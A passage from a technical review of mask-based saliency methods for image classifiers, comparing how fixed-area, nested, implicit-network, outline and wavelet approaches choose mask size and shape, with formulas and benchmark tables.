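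The target class can also change during the test, because after each randomisation the search uses whichever class now has the highest score, which may not be the class in the photograph. A mask can therefore change because the weights changed or because the target class did. Every mask in the test is also a smooth region covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the image, so even a random one looks tidy. A viewer can only judge whether the mask is in a strange place, and this judgement is fairly loose with three photographs and no measure of similarity.

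### The tests that are missing

There is some evidence on how settings affect fixed-area masks. Kolek and colleagues got consistent results at three target areas, Li and colleagues varied the temporal smoothing in video, and Elliott and colleagues changed the image size. Fong and colleagues report no test that varies the disc radius, the blur, the area-loss weight, the learning rate, the number of iterations, the temperature or the starting mask alone.

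Facebook archived the library in September 2021 with five issues open on its public list. In two of them, the same user asked about applying the mask search to custom datasets and to greyscale images. The other three concern different methods. None of the titles mentions how masks respond to their settings. Because the archive is read-only, the mismatches with the paper will stay in this copy of the code.

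Running the missing tests for ten alternative settings on 100 photographs at one area would probably take one graphics card a few hours. At the default 800 steps, that is 800,000 evaluations of a masked image.

These tests would also be more informative on fixed-area masks than on penalised ones, because fixing the area makes some results easy to interpret. Suppose two learning rates give different 10% masks for the flute photograph, with the same visible area, blur, disc radius and objective. If one mask scores 12 and the other 9, the second search failed, and the researcher can discard its mask. If both score 12, the photograph has two regions that serve equally well, and showing only one would mislead. With a penalty on area, the two masks would usually differ in size as well, and choosing between them would depend on the penalty weight. Scores can't be compared in this way across different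 blurs or objectives, because changing either changes what the score measures.

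## How do later methods choose the size and shape of the mask?

Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, object that the target area of the 2019 method "must be tuned to the dataset", just as a penalty weight must. Fong and colleagues used different lists of areas for PASCAL and COCO, which supports this objection. Singh and Namboodiri instead optimise for all areas together.

### One ordering for every area

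Singh and Namboodiri's search adjusts a map that gives each pixel an importance value, which can be any real number. The program smooths this map with a Gaussian filter, then applies a soft maximum to restore the contrast. They call the result, $\tilde m$, a schedule because it sets the order in which the program reveals pixels to the network.

From this ranking the program makes 20 masks, covering 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the image. A hard cut-off would have no useful derivative, so it uses a soft one:

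$$m_k(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tilde m(u)-t_k)}}.$$

Pixels with importance values far above the threshold $t_k$ get a mask value near 1, and those far below it get a value near 0. The program chooses each $t_k$ so that the squared mask values average $k/20$. It must recompute all the thresholds whenever the importance values change.

Here is a picture of five pixels with importance values 6, 3, 0, −3 and −6, cut into masks at steps of 20%:

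| Area | Threshold | Mask values |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 0.92, 0.38, 0.03, 0, 0 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.39, 0.03, 0 |
| 60% | −2.5 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.93, 0.39, 0.03 |
| 80% | −5.5 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.93, 0.39 |

Lowering the threshold raises every value, so each mask contains all the smaller ones. The search then maximises the sum of the raw class scores of the 20 masked images, minimises the scores of their complements, or does both. Each mask's area is already set, so the objective has no area term to weight.

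These areas are only nominal, though, because the constraint uses squared values, so a half-kept pixel counts as a quarter. The values of the 20% mask in the table add up to 27% of the picture. If all five importance values were ten times smaller, the "20%" mask would be 0.58, 0.51, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.30. These values add up to 44% of the picture and barely distinguish the pixels. Unlike the 2019 area loss, this objective has no term that pushes values towards 0 or 1. The masks in Singh and Namboodiri's pictures are fairly sharp, so the class score evidently spread the values out enough for those photographs.

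### What nesting costs

Forcing the masks to nest can change which region comes first. In the earlier example of the flautist, an ordering that starts with the hands scores $6+8=14$ over the first two areas, and one that starts with half of the flute and then adds the other half scores $3+12=15$. The second ordering has the higher total, although the hands are by far the best 5% mask. If the 5% mask counted double, the totals would be 20 and 18, and the hands would come first.

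The spacing of the areas therefore implicitly determines how much weight small and large masks get. With 20 evenly spaced masks, 16 cover more than 20% of the image, although 47 of the 58 photographs counted earlier needed 20% or less. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the best ordering, but replacing them with their logarithms might, even though it wouldn't change the best mask for a fixed area.

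The final output is the importance map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so finding how much of the photograph is enough still requires choosing a cut-off. Singh and Namboodiri plot the scores along the sequence for one photograph. The scores rise above that of the original and then fall back to it, as with the porcupine.

*Ablation Path Saliency* had already proposed a nested sequence of masks that grows at a constant rate. Its tests show that users still have to choose the amount of smoothing. In one version of the method, widening the smoothing filter from 2 to 7 pixels lowered pointing accuracy on 100 PASCAL photographs from 73.8% to 52.4%, well below the 71.4% achieved by always pointing at the centre. Heavy smoothing pushed the strongest point to the border, where part of the mask's soft edge falls outside the picture. Suppressing the border raised the accuracy to 76.4%.

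The paper also suggests a way to choose the smoothing width without human labels. With too little smoothing, many sequences get suspiciously high scores because their masks form adversarial patterns. In one test, these high scores disappeared at a width of 5 pixels, and pointing accuracy peaked at 7.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Singh and Namboodiri tested their orderings on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The overall score is the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. The last column gives the best overall score among four other methods: the gradient, guided backprop, GradCAM, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image.

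| Images | Network | Insertion | Deletion | Overall | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet8 | 0.663 | 0.201 | 0.463 | 0.476 |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.808 | 0.259 | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet8 | 0.680 | 0.236 | 0.443 | 0.365 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.858 | 0.243 | 0.615 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet8 | 0.609 | 0.119 | 0.490 | 0.350 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 0.677 | 0.151 | 0.526 | 0.391 |

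(The published table prints some entries with an extra digit, such as 0.4810 for 0.490. The values here are the ones that fit the subtraction.)

The orderings lead on 15 of the 18 measures, and all three exceptions are on MNIST. But for these tests the search optimised insertion and deletion together, which are also what the benchmark measures. The benchmark differs from the search objective in using 11 strictly binary masks and filling the removed pixels differently, but none of the four competitors optimises anything similar.

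Zhang and McMillan give a good reason to be cautious about such scores. Their masks, which were also nested but not smooth, had the highest Insertion scores of the methods they compared. To find out how the network was recognising the masked images, they switched off the internal channels that mattered most for the original photograph, one after another, until the photograph's class probability had halved. With those channels off, the masks kept about 79% to 82% of their Insertion score, so the network was mostly recognising the masked images by other features. Singh and Namboodiri's smoothing may well prevent this, but an Insertion score can't show whether it does.

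They compare their maps with fixed-area masks only visually, on ImageNet photographs classified by VGG16. They write that the fixed-area masks "fixate to a single region" while their own maps show more detail. They don't report the target area, and a larger one might have covered the missing regions. A numerical comparison on the small images would have needed a different smoothing radius, because the 2019 program's default smoothing disc is about 46 pixels wide and the images are only 32 pixels wide.

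### A mask for any requested area

Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, generate a separate mask for each area from one small network. They train a new network for each photograph. It takes a pixel's position and a requested area, and outputs the mask value at that pixel. At each of 4,000 training steps, they pick an area between 2.5% and 20%, generate the mask for it and apply the 2019 objective. After training, the network can produce a 7% or a 13% mask without another search. Masks for similar areas tend to look alike because one continuous function generates them, but the larger masks don't have to contain the smaller ones.

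This avoids having to choose a list of areas in advance. It keeps the area loss, the smoothing filter and the threshold for the smallest sufficient mask, and adds two new choices, the design of the small network and its random starting weights.

The area in Byra and Skibbe's method is also not strictly fixed. They use the probability as the score and give the averaged area loss a weight of 1. For a mask of only zeros and ones, that loss is the difference between the actual and requested shares of the image. A mask that should cover 5% but covers 15% therefore has a penalty of 0.1, and it still does better overall than a 5% mask if the extra region raises the probability by more than 0.1. Above the target, this is an ordinary area penalty, about 13 times as strong as the 2017 default. Byra and Skibbe report that the actual area follows the requested one more consistently than with the 2019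 method, but they don't say how large the errors are.

They measured precision, the share of the mask that lies on the labelled object. On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed outlines, their masks averaged 0.68 and fixed-area masks 0.63. On 2,230 difficult PASCAL photographs with only boxes drawn around the objects, the averages were 0.44 and 0.46, and the difference was not significant. Precision doesn't measure how much of the object the mask leaves out, so small masks have an advantage.

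Byra and Skibbe trained five networks for each photograph, using different random starting weights. For some photographs, the networks gave plausible masks that didn't overlap at all. The released 2019 search misses such alternatives because it always starts from the same point. Byra and Skibbe then looked for alternatives deliberately, by penalising overlap with the masks already found. Average precision fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. For a photograph of a boat, some of the five masks covered water and sky. This suggests that the classifier also associates boats with their surroundings, though penalising overlap with the best region may also produce masks that cover only weak evidence.

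Training takes about three minutes per photograph. Karimzadeh and colleagues timed the 2019 search at about six seconds on an older graphics card.

### A minimum and a maximum area

*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) allows a range of mask areas. It sorts the mask values as the 2019 method does, but compares them with two reference lists, one for the smallest permitted area and one for the largest. With ten cells and a range of 20% to 50%, a mask with three ones has no penalty. A mask with only one has a penalty of 0.1 because it is one cell short, and a mask with seven has a penalty of 0.2 because it has two too many.

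One later method trains a second network, the Explainer, on the classifier's training images instead of searching for a mask for each photograph. The Explainer then produces a mask for every class in a single pass. The method sets a range for the mask's area rather than one fixed value, so a bottle and a bus can have masks of different sizes. The objective also penalises the average mask value, so the size within that range still depends on the weight of the penalty. The method replaces one target area with two limits and three weights, which apply to area, roughness and how uncertain the classifier should become once the region is removed.

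Once trained, the Explainer processed 210 PASCAL photographs in 8 seconds, while fixed-area masks took almost six hours with the same classifier, VGG16. Training the Explainer took up to 12 hours.

Stalder and colleagues compared the Explainer's masks and the fixed-area masks with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. The Explainer's masks had the higher ratio of shared area to combined area for VGG16 (38.0% against 35.0% on PASCAL, 31.6% against 29.2% on COCO), while the fixed-area masks had the higher ratio for ResNet-50 (34.9% against 34.2% on PASCAL, 29.8% against 27.4% on COCO). The Explainer had the higher pixel accuracy in all four cases, but on COCO an empty mask scores 70.4%, more than either method, because most of each picture is background.

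A trained Explainer can also learn what bottles look like and outline them whether or not the classifier uses those pixels. A separate search for each photograph avoids this risk. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the Explainer may sometimes have learned to detect objects better than the classifier does.

### An outline described by 13 numbers

Karimzadeh and colleagues restrict the shape of the mask much more than the 2019 method does. Their mask is the inside of a closed curve around a movable centre. At angle $\theta$, the distance from the centre to the curve is

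$$\hat r(\theta) = r_0 + s\,\tanh\Big(\operatorname{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Big),$$

where $r_0$ is a basic radius and the Fourier coefficients $w_k$ add waves around the circle. The coefficient $w_2$ gives the curve two bulges, $w_3$ gives it three, and so on. The scale $s$ keeps the curve within set limits. With $K=5$ the search adjusts 13 numbers: two for the centre, one for the radius and two for each coefficient. The 2019 parameter mask has 1,024.

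The curve can't break into fragments or form fine patterns, so the method needs no smoothing kernel. It can mark a region as small as 0.8% of the image, while the smallest disc of the 2019 program covers 3.3%. But a straight line from the centre to any point inside the curve must stay inside it, which excludes holes, separate parts and strongly curved shapes.

The objective to minimise is

$$-\cos(e_p,e_o)+\cos(e_d,e_o)+\lambda_a\,\alpha+\lambda_r\sum_k k^2|w_k|^2.$$

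Here $e_o$ is the network's embedding of the original photograph, a list of numbers that it computes before the class scores. The network computes $e_p$ from the photograph with only the region preserved and $e_d$ from the photograph with the region deleted, and $\alpha$ is the share of the image inside the curve. The formula doesn't include a class, so the outline can't show why the network chose "flute" over "oboe".

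The two penalty weights that the 2019 method removed are both back. The last term penalises roughness, especially fast waves. The area weight changes during the search:

$$\lambda_a=\min\Big(5,\ \frac{1}{1-\cos(e_o,e_p)}\Big).$$

| Similarity of the preserved region to the original | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Area is cheap while the region preserves little of the embedding and becomes expensive once it preserves most of it. (In the paper's text, Karimzadeh and colleagues state that the weight rises as the embedding diverges from the original, but their formula does the reverse. The formula fits their aim of demanding a compact mask only once the embedding is preserved.)

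At the cap of 5, the curve stops growing when another 1% of the image would improve the two cosine terms by less than 0.05. With a cap of 2, this threshold would be 0.02, so the region would usually be larger. The cap therefore has the same function as the area weight of 2017. It is somewhat easier to transfer between networks, because doubling an embedding doesn't change its cosines, but networks differ in how much a blur changes their embeddings. If the fully blurred photograph already has a similarity of 0.9, preserving the whole photograph can gain at most 0.2. At a weight of 5, the penalty for a region covering just 4% of the image is already 0.2.

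In the fixed-area version, the area term becomes $\lambda_a|\alpha-\alpha^*|$, where $\alpha^*$ is the target area. Karimzadeh and colleagues ran it at targets from 10% to 70% and overlaid the resulting curves like a contour map. They also plotted class probability as the region grows, with a reference line for randomly placed circles. This reference is useful because only a well-placed region should beat a random circle of the same size. According to the caption, though, the circle line shows embedding similarity while the main curves show class probability, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

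The outlines are more stable in position than in shape. The curve stayed on the same object when the roughness weight varied, as it did in the test with nine starting positions. With 20 coefficients instead of five, strong penalties gave almost perfect circles and weak ones gave irregular curves. Karimzadeh and colleagues show both results in pictures but don't measure how similar the masks are.

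For several objects, the method moves several curves at once and combines them. The user has to choose the number of curves. In one example, four curves failed to cover the objects. Elongated objects remain difficult even with several curves.

### Outlines against smooth masks

Karimzadeh and colleagues compared their outlines with fixed-area smooth masks on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs. They used ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total weight that falls on the labelled object. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

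| Photographs | Network | Smooth masks | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.806 (0.738–0.874) | 0.779 (0.706–0.852) |
| ImageNet | DINO | 0.758 (0.683–0.833) | 0.814 (0.745–0.883) |
| COCO | ResNet-50 | 0.514 (0.443–0.585) | 0.602 (0.537–0.666) |
| COCO | DINO | 0.538 (0.469–0.608) | 0.652 (0.586–0.718) |

With only 100 photographs in each row, the two methods' intervals overlap in all four rows. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so comparing each gap with its own uncertainty is better. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, only the gap of 0.114 in the last row would pass the usual 5% test. Both methods used the same photographs, so comparing the results photograph by photograph would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report this.

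The masks also differed in size. Karimzadeh and colleagues report the Gini index, a measure of sparseness. For a mask of zeros and ones, it equals 1 minus the share of the image that the mask keeps. The index is about 0.91 for the smooth masks in every row, so they covered roughly 9% of the image. For the outlines, it implies coverage of about 14% and 10% on ImageNet and 16% and 11% on COCO. A smaller region usually fits inside an object more easily, which makes the outlines' lead on COCO more impressive and their small deficit on ImageNet with ResNet-50 less worrying. Running the fixed-area version of the outlines at 9% would have separated the effect of shape from that of size.

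The evidence is weaker for a second claim in the abstract, that the outlines keep a positive faithfulness correlation with DINO. A positive correlation means that removing regions the map marks as more important tends to lower the network's output more. The main table gives a correlation of 0.045, but the appendix gives −0.033 for the same test, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051, so the evidence doesn't show that the correlation is positive.

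### Other ways to prevent artificial patterns

Multiscale masks don't require a smooth region or a fixed area. Kolek and colleagues prove that, for an image of unlimited resolution, a mask over shearlet weights can't create an edge that the image lacks. An edge appears as weights that shrink slowly from coarse shearlets to fine ones, and multiplying weights by mask values between 0 and 1 can't make them shrink more slowly. On real photographs, which have limited resolution, their method, ShearletX, did add a few edges.

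In return, the user has to set the two penalty weights described earlier. The brightness penalty matters because CartoonX, an earlier method without it, left blurry patches that were hard to interpret. The user also has to choose what replaces the deleted shearlet weights. Kolek and colleagues use random noise matched to the photograph's shearlet weights.

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) needs only one such weight. It masks wavelets, which are similar to shearlets but less elongated, and can remove up to 90% of them while keeping the class score about the same or higher.

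That figure isn't comparable to a 10% mask, because a small share of the wavelets can leave something visible everywhere in the picture. In the simplest wavelet system, 49 coarse values, about 0.1% of the total for a 224×224 greyscale picture, are enough to show the whole picture as a mosaic of 32×32-pixel blocks. Masking wavelets suits someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on texture or on shape, but the size of the mask is harder to check than with a fixed-area mask.

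Zhang and McMillan let the mask take any shape but restrict the search for it. Their filter, ClipGrad, compares the network's internal activations for the masked image with those for the original. If a change to the mask would push an activation further from its original value, the filter sets that part of the gradient to zero. The gradient then does little to reinforce artificial patterns that work through unusual features.

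The filter has no radius or weight to set, and Zhang and McMillan report that it gives coherent maps without a smoothness requirement. The user still chooses between a strict version, which blocks every change away from the original activations, and a looser one, which blocks only increases in units that were inactive for the original photograph. The looser version keeps more of the Insertion score. Their masks also need a list of target areas and a weight for the penalty on missing them.
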